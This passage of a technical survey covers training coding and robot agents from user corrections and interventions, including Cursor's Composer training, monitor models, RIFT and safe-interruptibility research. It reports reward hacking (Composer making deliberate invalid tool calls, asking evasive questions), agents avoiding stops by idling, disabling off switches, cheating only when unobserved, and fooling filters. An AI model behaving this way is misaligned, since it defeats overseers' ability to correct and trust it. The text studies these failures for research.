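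Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead have the agent decide when to ask for help. With their method, AIM, a person has to watch for mistakes only during the first one or two runs. AIM uses the same pairs of human and agent actions as PVP, with the signs reversed, to train a function Q that is high where a person would probably step in:

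loss = (Q(s, human action) + 1)² + d × (Q(s, agent action) − 1)²

Here d is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount, and 0 otherwise. A second term spreads the values to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The agent asks when Q exceeds the 95th percentile of its recorded steps, and takes control back when its proposals are close enough to the human's actions.

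In a driving simulator, AIM succeeded in 82 percent of test drives, compared with 61 percent for HG-DAgger and 84 percent for the expert program that taught them. Each method had 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. HG-DAgger's expert spent more than half of those steps watching, so AIM learned from about twice as many expert actions. That is a real advantage if watching is as tiring as driving. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method in which the agent asks for help when it is uncertain or at risk, reached 58 percent with slightly more expert actions than AIM, so the timing of the requests evidently mattered too.

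Cai and colleagues used only programs as experts and assumed that they always acted correctly. They say they did not test people partly because results with people vary a great deal between trials, a difficulty AIM would have to overcome. A learned criterion would make the timing of requests more regular, but the answers would still depend on who was helping. It also might not catch the false assumption in the coding run, because the agent would have no reason to ask about time zones unless earlier corrections had involved them.

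Finally, several people could judge the same run. If three careful users from the example judged every step independently and the trainer followed the majority, the majority would catch 90 percent of the faulty steps and object to fewer than 1 percent of the sound ones. About 97 percent of its objections would be right, and 2.6 percent of the steps it let pass would be faulty. A majority of three hands-off users would catch only 3 percent of the faulty steps, fewer than one such user alone, because two of them would rarely object to the same step. If the trainer acted on any single objection instead, the three would catch 27 percent.

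This would be expensive, and hard to do live, since the first person to take over changes the run for everyone else. The others would have to judge a recording. That works for marking mistakes but less well for collecting corrections, because they couldn't see how the agent responded to their corrections. Their judgements also wouldn't be fully independent. In the coding example, three people watching only the program's output would all have missed the false assumption until the test at step 18.

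## Training software agents on user corrections

When a person takes over a robot arm, the log records movements that the robot could have made itself. A user correcting a coding agent is more likely to type a sentence. In the sales-report example, the user's note that the shop stores local time explains the mistake at step 12 better than a demonstration could, but it isn't an action the agent can copy. An agent trained to imitate the note would learn to write notes about time zones instead of learning to check the database.

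A trainer therefore has to convert the user's words into a target for the agent's actions. The trainer can reduce the message to a reward, use it to build a pair of better and worse versions, copy the user's edits, or show the message to the model and measure how its choices change.

### A reward for the whole turn

The crudest conversion keeps only whether the user was satisfied. A second model reads the user's next message and gives the preceding turn a reward r, for instance 1 for approval, −1 for a complaint and 0 if the message is unclear. In simplified form, training then maximises:

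r × (sum of log π(a | s) over the agent's steps in the turn)

In the coding run, the turn covers steps 1 to 21 and ends with the user stopping the agent, so r is −1. Training makes the false assumption at step 12 less likely, along with the 11 sensible steps before it. This does little harm with enough runs, because agents read files in both good and bad turns, so the effects on file reading roughly cancel. Unchecked assumptions appear mostly in turns that end in complaints, so they still become less likely. With few runs, the effects on the sensible steps don't cancel, and the agent becomes less likely to take them.

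*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores smaller units, using a judge to rate each action by what comes immediately after it, such as a user's reply or a tool's output. The user's stop would count against step 21 alone. Step 12 would probably score well, because nothing went visibly wrong until the test at step 18.

If the user edits the agent's work, the size of the edit can serve as a penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the agent's version into the user's. This measures how much the user changed, not how serious the mistake was. If the agent wrote 200 lines of code for a sales report and the user changed three to fix a time conversion, the penalty would be tiny, even though the error had put sales in the wrong month.

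### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on user reactions at a very large scale. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe how the company updates its coding model, Composer:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
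3. The training system adjusts the model's weights according to those rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and users' responses to it supply the next round of data.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and nearly all the training data comes from the version it is about to update. Even so, Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say they need large batches to make progress.

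Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model. Tab suggests code, and the user either accepts it or ignores it and keeps typing. Each reaction therefore concerns one suggestion, whereas a reaction to Composer may cover many steps.

In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others the old one, training on Composer 1.5 had these effects:

| Measure | Change (%) |
|---|---|
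| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28 |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13 |
| Time the user waits for a response | −10.3 |

Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates or margins of error, but a rough calculation shows why so much data is necessary. Suppose that 46 percent of turns draw a dissatisfied reply, which was the pushback rate in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, and that the 3.13 percent drop is relative. The rate would fall to 44.6 percent. Cursor would need about 19,000 independent turns with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A company with a few hundred users would struggle to tell whether such an update had helped.

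The test is good evidence that users responded differently to the new version, but weaker evidence that the code improved. The two behavioural measures probably resemble the rewards Cursor trained on, and Composer learned to exploit flaws in those rewards. Shorter waits may also explain part of the drop in complaints.

Most of Composer's feedback currently arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since users would be judging a finished result. Each reward would have to cover even more steps.

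### A preference for the corrected version

A trainer can keep more of the correction by comparing the version the user rejected with one the user accepted, or would have accepted. The usual method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, with this loss:

−log σ(β × [log (π(accepted) / π_ref(accepted)) − log (π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

This is the loss from the driving method PPL with one addition, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss therefore falls only as the model favours the accepted version more strongly than the frozen copy does.

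In the coding run, the user repaired the code by hand, so the log already contains a pair of versions, the files as the agent left them at step 21 and as the user left them at step 24. Misra and colleagues point out that such a pair is useful even if the edit is incomplete. The user's version only has to be better than the agent's, whereas training the agent to copy it requires it to be good.

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) address cases where a user complains about an answer without supplying a better one. They have a language model rewrite the answer using the complaint, then train on the original and the rewrite as a pair. In WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, they found that users tried again with some feedback in about 27 percent of their messages and expressed praise or satisfaction in just over 1 percent.

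Rewriting is harder for an agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot's rewrite is one new answer, but an agent's work after step 12 depends on what it did at that step. The trainer would have to restore the project to its state after step 11, give the agent the user's note, and run the job again from there. The resulting pair would compare two whole courses of action, and the trainer would still have to choose step 12 as the starting point.

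### Imitating the user's edit

The closest equivalent to copying a robot takeover is to train on the finished edit. If x is the request with its context and y′ is the version the user ended up with, training maximises:

average of log π(y′ | x)

In the example, this teaches the agent to answer a request for a sales report with code that treats times as local, although the request never mentioned that. The code works for this shop but would be wrong for one that stores its times in UTC. The edit includes the corrected code but not the check that would have led the agent to write it.

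Misra and colleagues prove that imitation, preferences and edit costs can each work better than the others, depending on the users and the data. They therefore train several policies on the same edits, each with a different objective, and choose between them once the agent is in use. The system mostly uses whichever policy's outputs have needed the least editing so far and occasionally tries the others. In two tests with simulated users, this combination did better than any one kind of feedback. It also adapted when the users in deployment differed from those in the training data, which is likely when a coding agent gains new customers.

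### Showing the model the later correction

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) makes fuller use of the user's words. Language models can often fix an answer after reading a complaint about it, and the method uses this ability to identify which parts of the original answer the complaint concerns.

Their method takes the conversation so far, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o. The same model then goes through its old answer again, with o added to the prompt as a future message. It writes nothing new. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the system records how much the added message changes the probability of what the model had written:

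advantage of a token = log π(token | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(token | x, earlier tokens)

A negative advantage means that the model would have been less likely to write the token if it had known what the user was going to say. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities towards the revised ones by minimising:

sum over tokens of KL(π(· | x, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | x, o, earlier tokens))

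The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The revised probabilities stay fixed during each update, so the model learns to act as though it had already read the correction. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to match another's probabilities, but here both are the same model with different prompts.

Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the calculation to chat, but it can also be applied to an agent's run. The table uses invented probabilities to show what might happen if the model processed the coding run again with the user's note about local time in its context.

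| Step in the coding run | Probability without the note | Probability with the note | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: reads a file | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 12: assumes UTC | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.2 |
| 14: converts from UTC | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.1 |
| 19: changes the figures the test expects | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.4 |

The largest penalty falls on the false assumption, nine steps before the stop, and the sound step gets none. No one has to choose a window or label the step where the error began. This works only if the model can connect the note to the right decision. If the note had described only the symptom, the model might have attributed the error to the code that prints the report.

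The method also copes with one kind of inconsistency between users, which is that some never comment on an answer and just ask for something else. When the next message was an unrelated arithmetic problem, the advantages for the previous answer stayed close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from it. A method that treated the change of subject as approval would have reinforced the whole answer.

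In a case like this, the method has the same main weakness as imitation. The user's note already gives the model the fact that the shop uses local time, so the model doesn't need to check. Its revised probabilities at step 12 may favour writing local-time code at once, and a model trained on them would learn to guess local time. A trainer could get a better target by rewriting the user's note as a message such as "check how the database stores its times".

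### Hints for single steps

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes Cursor's use of hints of this kind. Cursor's runs can last for hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step barely affects the final reward. In its example, the agent tries to call a tool that does not exist, receives the error "Tool not found" and continues with hundreds of valid calls. Cursor inserts a reminder listing the available tools just before the bad call and records the model's revised probabilities. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities for that turn only. The ordinary reward for the whole run still applies.

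Cursor applied the method to behaviour ranging from coding style to how the model communicates with users. The company says it constructed the hints itself and does not mention taking them from users' corrections. It also gives no figure for how much the hints improved the model.

*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds reminders after a coding agent has failed a task. A global reminder, based on the final tests, stays in view for the entire run. A local reminder, based on something the agent overlooked, such as an error message, appears only before the next decision. A copy of the model reads the reminders and supplies revised probabilities, and the agent learns to match those probabilities without seeing the reminders. On successful runs, the agent learns to repeat what it did.

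The user's corrections in the coding run would divide in the same way. The fact that the shop stores local time matters wherever the code handles dates, while an instruction not to change the expected figures matters most just after the failed test. Luo and colleagues also discard any reminder that reveals the reference solution, which should reduce the risk of teaching the agent to guess.

OPRD raised a small model's success rate on three sets of coding tasks by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and cut its errors on another 200 tasks from 446 to 222. But these figures compare the finished agent with a base model that had not gone through the two earlier training stages, so they overstate what the reminders contributed. The reminders also came from tests and tool output, which tend to be more precise than user corrections.

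Wang and colleagues compared rewards and hints more directly in OpenClaw-RL, testing them separately and together. Their judge turns a user's message into a hint only if the message contains a usable correction. The policy then learns from the hint by distillation. In the experiment, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with an unstated preference, such as homework answers that didn't look machine-written. The table shows how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user three sessions in a row.

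| Method | Average number of sessions |
|---|---|
| Rewards and hints together | 10.3 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 |
| Stored notes about the user, no training (best of two systems) | 14.5 |
| Hints only | 29.7 |

Hints carry more information than rewards, but many messages contain no usable hint, which probably explains why learning from hints alone was so slow. In a test with a larger model, adding carefully chosen hints to the rewards shortened learning from 15.8 sessions to about 12.5, while adding randomly chosen hints made no difference. The preferences were about style, and a simulated user could check most of them by looking for bold text or counting words. An agent would probably need longer to learn from complaints about mistaken assumptions.

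### When conversational feedback helps and when it harms

Studies of real conversations have found conflicting results on whether training on users' feedback improves a model. The clearest negative result comes from Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took requests that had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer them again, once with the complaint included and once without it. They then trained two small models to imitate the new answers. The table shows the results for requests from WildChat.

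| Training answers | Vicuna, short questions | Mistral, short questions | Vicuna, complex requests | Mistral, complex requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To the same requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and hurt both on WildBench, which has longer requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified. A model trained to satisfy wishes users had not yet expressed may pay less attention to what they did write. An agent that learned to assume local time would make the same mistake.

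They also found that some users thanked a model for answering a harmful request that it should have refused. A reward based on satisfaction would reinforce that behaviour.

Jin and colleagues got better results with preferences. After training on rewrites guided by complaints, their model won 52.0 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT's original answers, up from 32.5 percent. Training on rewrites made without the complaints reached 46.3 percent, so the complaints account for about 6 points of the nearly 20-point gain. On two general benchmarks, the complaints added about a point or less.

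Filtering mattered much more. Jin and colleagues removed low-quality examples and used a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to discard rewrites that were worse than the original. In a separate test, removing these filters cut the gain on the user comparisons from 23.4 to 2.5 points.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to an intervention with a known error, simulated users told the model only which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, based on steps that human annotators had marked. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. Knowing where an error is can evidently help even without a correction, though real users would misidentify the faulty step more often.

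Kleine Buening and colleagues found smaller but broader gains from distillation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 exchanges from conversations chosen because they contained feedback, and it improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures. When trained on randomly selected conversations, it improved slightly on general chat and instruction-following but lost 0.6 points on difficult prompts, mostly mathematics and coding. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on general chat and lost 1.2 on the difficult prompts. Even these small losses are a reason for caution, because an agent's work is closer to the difficult prompts.

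The training method seems to explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained by imitation, and Jin and colleagues found that imitating their rewrites worked less well than learning from the pairs. But the studies also used different models, data and benchmarks, so none of them settles which method uses feedback best.

All three studies concern chat. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) instead tested agents that complete tasks, training them each night on the day's attempts that users seemed to approve of. The users were simulated, and the agents were small language models that shopped on a mock website or handled customer-service requests. A separate model used each user's reaction to classify the attempt as worth learning from or not.

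In one version of the experiment, the reading model misclassified polite remarks as approval. Users who had given up thanked the agents for trying, so the agents trained on those failures as if they were successes. Three of five agents collapsed after the first night. Kongsilp then built a reading model that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five agents using this model performed close to the level of agents trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, their performance had fallen to that of agents that judged their own work, apparently because so few attempts passed the stricter test.

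The customer-service agents had a different problem, which was that customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking or order. The reading model interpreted the customers correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. A shop owner whose sales report looked plausible might thank a coding agent too. Across 97 of the shopping experiments, agents with more failures among their lessons tended to end up performing worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

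### Training a monitor to step in

Corrections can also train a separate model that monitors the agent. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes HiSentinel, a small model that checks each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. HiSentinel can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause the run to ask a person for something only they can provide.

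Its training data consist of 6,923 decision points from recorded coding runs, about a third of them from SWE-chat. Most of the labels come from GPT-5.5 rather than from users' own interventions. GPT-5.5 read what happened after each decision and judged whether stepping in would have made success more likely, and human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it suggested. Sessions in which an agent had asked its user a question supplied natural examples of when to pause.

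The difficulty is that the monitor must decide before anyone knows what the action will lead to. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a larger model, the teacher, which sees the rest of the run, and have the monitor learn from its judgements. In simplified form, the monitor's loss is:

−log p(correct choice | run so far) + λ × m × KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ monitor's probabilities)

The constant λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. The switch m is 1 if the teacher chose correctly and seeing the rest of the run made it more confident, and 0 otherwise. The teacher therefore has no effect on the monitor where hindsight didn't help.

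A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 tasks with the larger of two monitors, compared with 15 without it. With the monitor, it solved eight tasks that it had failed on its own and failed one that it had solved. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of the monitor's 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. Without the teacher's hindsight, the agent solved 17 tasks. Fifty tasks is a small test, however. When the researchers reused some of the monitor's earlier calculations to save time, slight numerical differences changed a few of its decisions, and the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

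On a separate set of failed runs, HiSentinel identified the exact step of the decisive error only 9.8 percent of the time. It can still help, because advice a few steps late may save a run. In the coding example, it might stop the agent at step 12, without knowing anything about the shop, because nothing the agent had read supported the assumption about UTC. The coding agent learns nothing from the advice, so it would need the same help on its next job.

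### Mid-run stops compared with later feedback

No public study appears to have trained a coding or web agent on real users' mid-run interventions and compared the result with training on what users write after a turn. Cursor's A/B figures don't separate the two. The chat studies use only messages sent after an answer was complete. OpenClaw-RL's personal agents and Kongsilp's agents learned from simulated users.

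It isn't obvious whether stops or later complaints would be more useful for training. A stop leaves fewer steps to search for the error than a complaint about the finished job, but in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, such complaints outnumber stops by about ten to one. Stops also come disproportionately from people who watch the agent closely, whose preferences may differ from those of other users.

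A fair comparison would give similar users the same agent and the same tasks. One group could stop the agent at any time, and the other could respond only after it had finished. Researchers would then train a separate copy of the agent on each group's corrections. They would use equal numbers of corrections in one test and equal amounts of users' time in another, because watching an agent takes more effort than reading its result. Simulated users would make this much cheaper, and Baumann and colleagues suggest training such simulators on SWE-chat. But a simulator would have to reproduce when people look away and how long they hesitate, and Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of a coding environment to model.

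## What agents learn when being interrupted is penalised

The simplest way to train a software agent on mid-run stops would be to use the rule from RLIF, a robot-learning method that gives a reward of −1 for the step before each intervention and 0 for every other step. An agent can get a perfect score under this rule either by doing its job well enough that nobody needs to stop it or by never attempting anything that somebody might stop.

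### The lander that never lands

Pronovost and colleagues saw this with a simulated spacecraft that was supposed to land on a pad. An automatic supervisor stopped the run whenever the craft was near the ground and descending too fast. RLIF's policies learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The expected rate of interventions is then a simple weighted sum:

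rate of interventions = sum over situations s and actions a of (how often the policy takes a in s) × (chance that the supervisor then intervenes)

The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat sides and sharp corners. If height represents the rate of interventions, the polytope is like a cut gemstone resting on a table, and the policies with the fewest interventions are the points that touch the table. Together these points form a face, which can be a single corner, an edge or a whole flat side.

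The size of the face depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the face is a single corner, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task perfectly. If the supervisor stops only one particular blunder, the face contains every policy that avoids it, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure informativeness by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. The smaller the difference, the more informative the interventions. The lander's supervisor was uninformative in this sense, since it did not intervene when the lander landed safely or when it hovered out of reach.

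Suppose the user in the coding example stopped the agent only for changing a test's expected figures. The agent could avoid being stopped by converting the times correctly, deleting the test, never running it, or reading files indefinitely. A penalty for being stopped gives the agent no reason to prefer the correct conversion to the other three.

### A one-step example

When many policies avoid interventions equally well, another part of the training method determines which one the agent learns. RLIF's algorithm has a small bonus for entropy, or randomness, which keeps the agent exploring. Pronovost and colleagues propose replacing this bonus with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

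An invented task with a single step shows the difference. The starting policy finishes the task with probability 0.6, idles with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.3. The supervisor stops only failures, at a cost of 1. If ω is the weight of the bonus or penalty, the trained policy's probabilities are proportional to:

with entropy: e^(−cost/ω)

with closeness to the starting policy: starting probability × e^(−cost/ω)

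As ω approaches zero, the exponential goes to 0 for failing and stays at 1 for the other two outcomes. Finishing and idling then become equally likely with the entropy term, but they keep their original ratio of 6 to 1 with the closeness term, which makes the chance of finishing 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86.

| Policy | Finishes (%) | Idles (%) | Fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 30 |
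| Trained with entropy | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Trained to stay close to the start | 86 | 14 | 0 |

With an entropy bonus, training removes every intervention but makes the agent worse at its task. A very large ω is worse still, because it makes the three outcomes almost equally likely and raises failures to about 33 percent. Pronovost and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus can raise the rate of interventions in this way, but a penalty centred on the starting policy cannot.

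But the 86 percent depends on a good starting policy. The stops removed the failures but gave no evidence that finishing is better than idling. If the starting policy had finished 20 percent of the time and idled 50 percent, a policy kept close to it would finish only 29 percent of the time, and entropy would do better. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that no rule for choosing among the policies on a face is best for every task.

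### RIFT under weak, late and mistaken stops

Pronovost and colleagues call their method Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It trains the policy to maximise:

expected sum over steps of γᵗ × [−(chance of an intervention) − ω × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)]

The KL divergence, which the distillation methods also use, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In most of the tests, the starting policy was trained to imitate demonstrations, so it contained some knowledge of the task. Pronovost and colleagues show that when ω is very small, RIFT in effect uses the logarithm of the starting policy's probabilities as a reward and maximises it among the behaviours that avoid interventions. RLIF's entropy bonus corresponds to a reward of zero for all of those behaviours.

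With the supervisor that watched for fast descents, RIFT learned to land. It also did better than RLIF on a simulated running robot and a simulated walker, across a range of thresholds for how bad an action had to be before the supervisor stepped in. It outperformed RLIF most when interventions were uninformative and the starting policy was good. But it could not make up for everything the supervisor ignored, and some RIFT policies crashed when the lander's supervisor used only horizontal measurements.

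In another test, the supervisor was so strict that it would have stopped some of the expert's landings. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and to circle back for a second attempt when the first failed. Neither behaviour appeared in the demonstrations or the starting policy.

The table shows the lander's success rate when the supervision was faulty. Some runs had delayed stops, some had missed stops and some had stops for no reason.

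| Fault in the supervision | RLIF (%) | RIFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62–66 | 99 |
| Stop comes 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stop comes 20 steps late | 35 | 99 |
| Stop comes 64 steps late | 2 | 99 |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the steps it should stop | 31 | 99 |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20 | 95 |
| Supervisor wrongly stops about 90% of good runs | 67 | 91 |
| Supervisor wrongly stops about 99% of good runs | 59 | 61 |

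Most of RLIF's figures have a margin of error of 15 to 25 percentage points, so differences between neighbouring rows mean little. RIFT tolerated missed stops better than false ones. Missed stops only weaken the average penalty, from −1 to −0.01 if the supervisor misses 99 percent. A false stop also ends the run, so with enough of them the agent rarely gets to practise the landing.

These are very good results for noisy supervision, but the noise was unusually easy to learn from. Every late stop was late by the same number of steps, whereas people's delays vary with how visible the error is. The missed stops were random, so a supervisor that missed 99 percent of bad steps still caught some of every kind. A user who never reads the tests will miss every error in them, and more runs with the same user won't supply the missing stops.

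The supervisors were computer programs, not people, and in most experiments they used a policy already trained on the true reward to judge how bad an action was. The lander agent trained for 2.5 million steps, 250 times as many as the person in the PPL driving experiment supervised. Pronovost and colleagues say they chose simulation because it is hard to control how people intervene. That was reasonable for testing their theory, but it leaves open how RIFT would perform when people do the stopping.

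They also built a case in which RIFT should fail, by training a starting policy only on the intervention penalty so that it contained no other information about the task. That policy landed almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed the rate. A coding agent usually starts from a model with a good deal of programming knowledge, which is encouraging, but that knowledge would not include how a particular shop handles time zones.

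### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues describe a similar case in a commercial product. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer, which learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

In one case, Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Training on failed attempts discouraged further attempts, but nothing discouraged the invalid calls because they never reached the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

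Discarding interrupted runs changes which choices appear to work. The post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which an agent chooses between action b, worth 1/2 on average, and action a, worth 1/3. Action a sometimes leads to a state where a human always interrupts, and its other outcome is worth 2/3. If the trainer deletes every interrupted run, only the 2/3 outcome remains for a, so a looks better than b. The agent then chooses a, and humans have to interrupt it more often. The bias can remain even if humans interrupt in that state only most of the time.

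In its other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could bring a bad reward, while a question carried no such risk. Jackson and colleagues note that asking remained safer however rarely Composer edited, so the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward unchanged. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they don't describe the new formula.

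Penalising every question would have been a poor fix. In the coding example, asking whether the database stored local time would have prevented the false assumption at step 12. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the reward has to distinguish useful questions from evasive ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to get away with in production than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Both exploits happened because the reward did not capture what users want. Users are also less reliable at exposing exploits than this argument suggests. Someone who receives a broken tool call will probably complain, but a polite question looks diligent, and a graph of editing rates revealed that exploit, not user complaints.

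A penalty for stops would have the same weakness. A user can't interrupt an edit that the agent never starts, so asking questions, writing long plans and declining difficult jobs would all reduce the number of stops.

### Agents that ignore interruptions

In contrast, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims to let people interrupt an agent repeatedly without the agent learning to prevent or cause interruptions. It defines an agent as safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, the agent comes to behave as though nobody would ever interrupt it again.

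"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry a box in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If each run is a single job, going outside is worth 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from these results will stay inside and sort, although carrying boxes is the more important job and the robot did nothing wrong.

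Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its action values. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules. Q-learning uses the same update as RLIF, with the value of the best action in the next situation. Sarsa uses the action actually taken there instead:

Q(s, a) ← reward + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next situation)

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's own action. In their example, a robot can stay inside or go outside to carry boxes, but a human shuts it down outside on wet days. Q-learning values going outside at γ × 1 because it uses the value of the best action there, carrying a box, even on days when the human shut the robot down. The robot therefore keeps going out. Sarsa uses the actions that actually happened, including the shutdowns, so it values going outside at γ × 0.5 and the robot stays in.

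Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too, if it uses the action its policy would have chosen instead of the one the human imposed. Both proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation. A supervisor who always interrupted in the same place could prevent that, so the chance of an interruption can only approach certainty gradually. The proofs also assume a limited number of situations, with a separate stored value for each action. Neural networks don't meet that condition, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be safely interruptible.

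Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a method's response to interruptions depends on the objective it ends up satisfying. Researchers had for a time explained Q-learning and Sarsa's different responses to interruptions by the fact that Q-learning can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, while Sarsa evaluates the policy in use. But the modified Sarsa also evaluates its own policy, and it ignores interruptions. Methods that look for the policy with the highest total reward in practice take interruptions fully into account. The usual training of software agents on a reward for the whole turn or run is probably closer to this group than to Q-learning.

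In one experiment, a supervisor could prevent the agent from reaching its goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Standard Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which keeps the variations of a policy that earn the most reward, learned to disable it.

In another experiment, the agent's task had a flaw in its reward, which the agent could exploit in a simulation or in reality. A supervisor tested the agent's policy in the simulation and aborted the real run if the policy cheated there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. It received much less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its failures made the flaw obvious.

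Safe interruptibility conflicts with penalising stops. RLIF uses Q-learning's update, but this does not make the agent safely interruptible, because the interruption itself changes the reward. If a trainer added RLIF's penalty to the warehouse task, going outside would lose half a point on average. Even under Q-learning, it would be worth only about 0.5, and the robot would stay in. A trainer therefore has to decide whether the agent should learn to avoid or ignore each interruption.

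An agent that learns to avoid interruption may do so in ways the trainer did not intend. Langlois and Everitt mention earlier work in which an agent supervised by a filter trained to block bad actions learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter. A coding agent might similarly learn to make its doubtful changes in long files that users seldom read, or to leave out the printed report that would have revealed the wrong month.

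### What a stop can tell the agent

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward for the task is already correct, so an interruption gives no new information about what people want, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. The rain, for example, is no reason to value boxes less. But the user in the coding example stopped the agent because it was altering a test, and an agent trained to ignore that interruption would have to learn from some other source that it shouldn't alter the test.

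Langlois and Everitt give an example of the drawback. Their agent could drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with learning rules that led them to leave the off switch alone also drank the whisky, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Whisky and interruption both replace the agent's chosen actions, and each learning rule either accounts for the replacement in both cases or ignores it in both. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases only by deciding which changes to the agent's actions count as part of the environment and which are external to it.

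*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a reason to accept interruptions because they are informative. The agent aims to benefit a human but is uncertain how much its proposed action would help. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

For example, suppose the action has a 70 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30 percent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so letting the human decide is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7 on average, and the agent gains nothing by disabling the switch.

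The argument weakens as the human makes more mistakes. If the human judges correctly with probability q in both cases, letting the human decide is worth 7q − 3(1 − q), or 10q − 3, which is more than 4 only if q is above 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. An agent that is certain about the value of its action also has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. These results concern an agent that already has the right kind of uncertainty, and a fixed penalty of −1 for each stop does not create that uncertainty.

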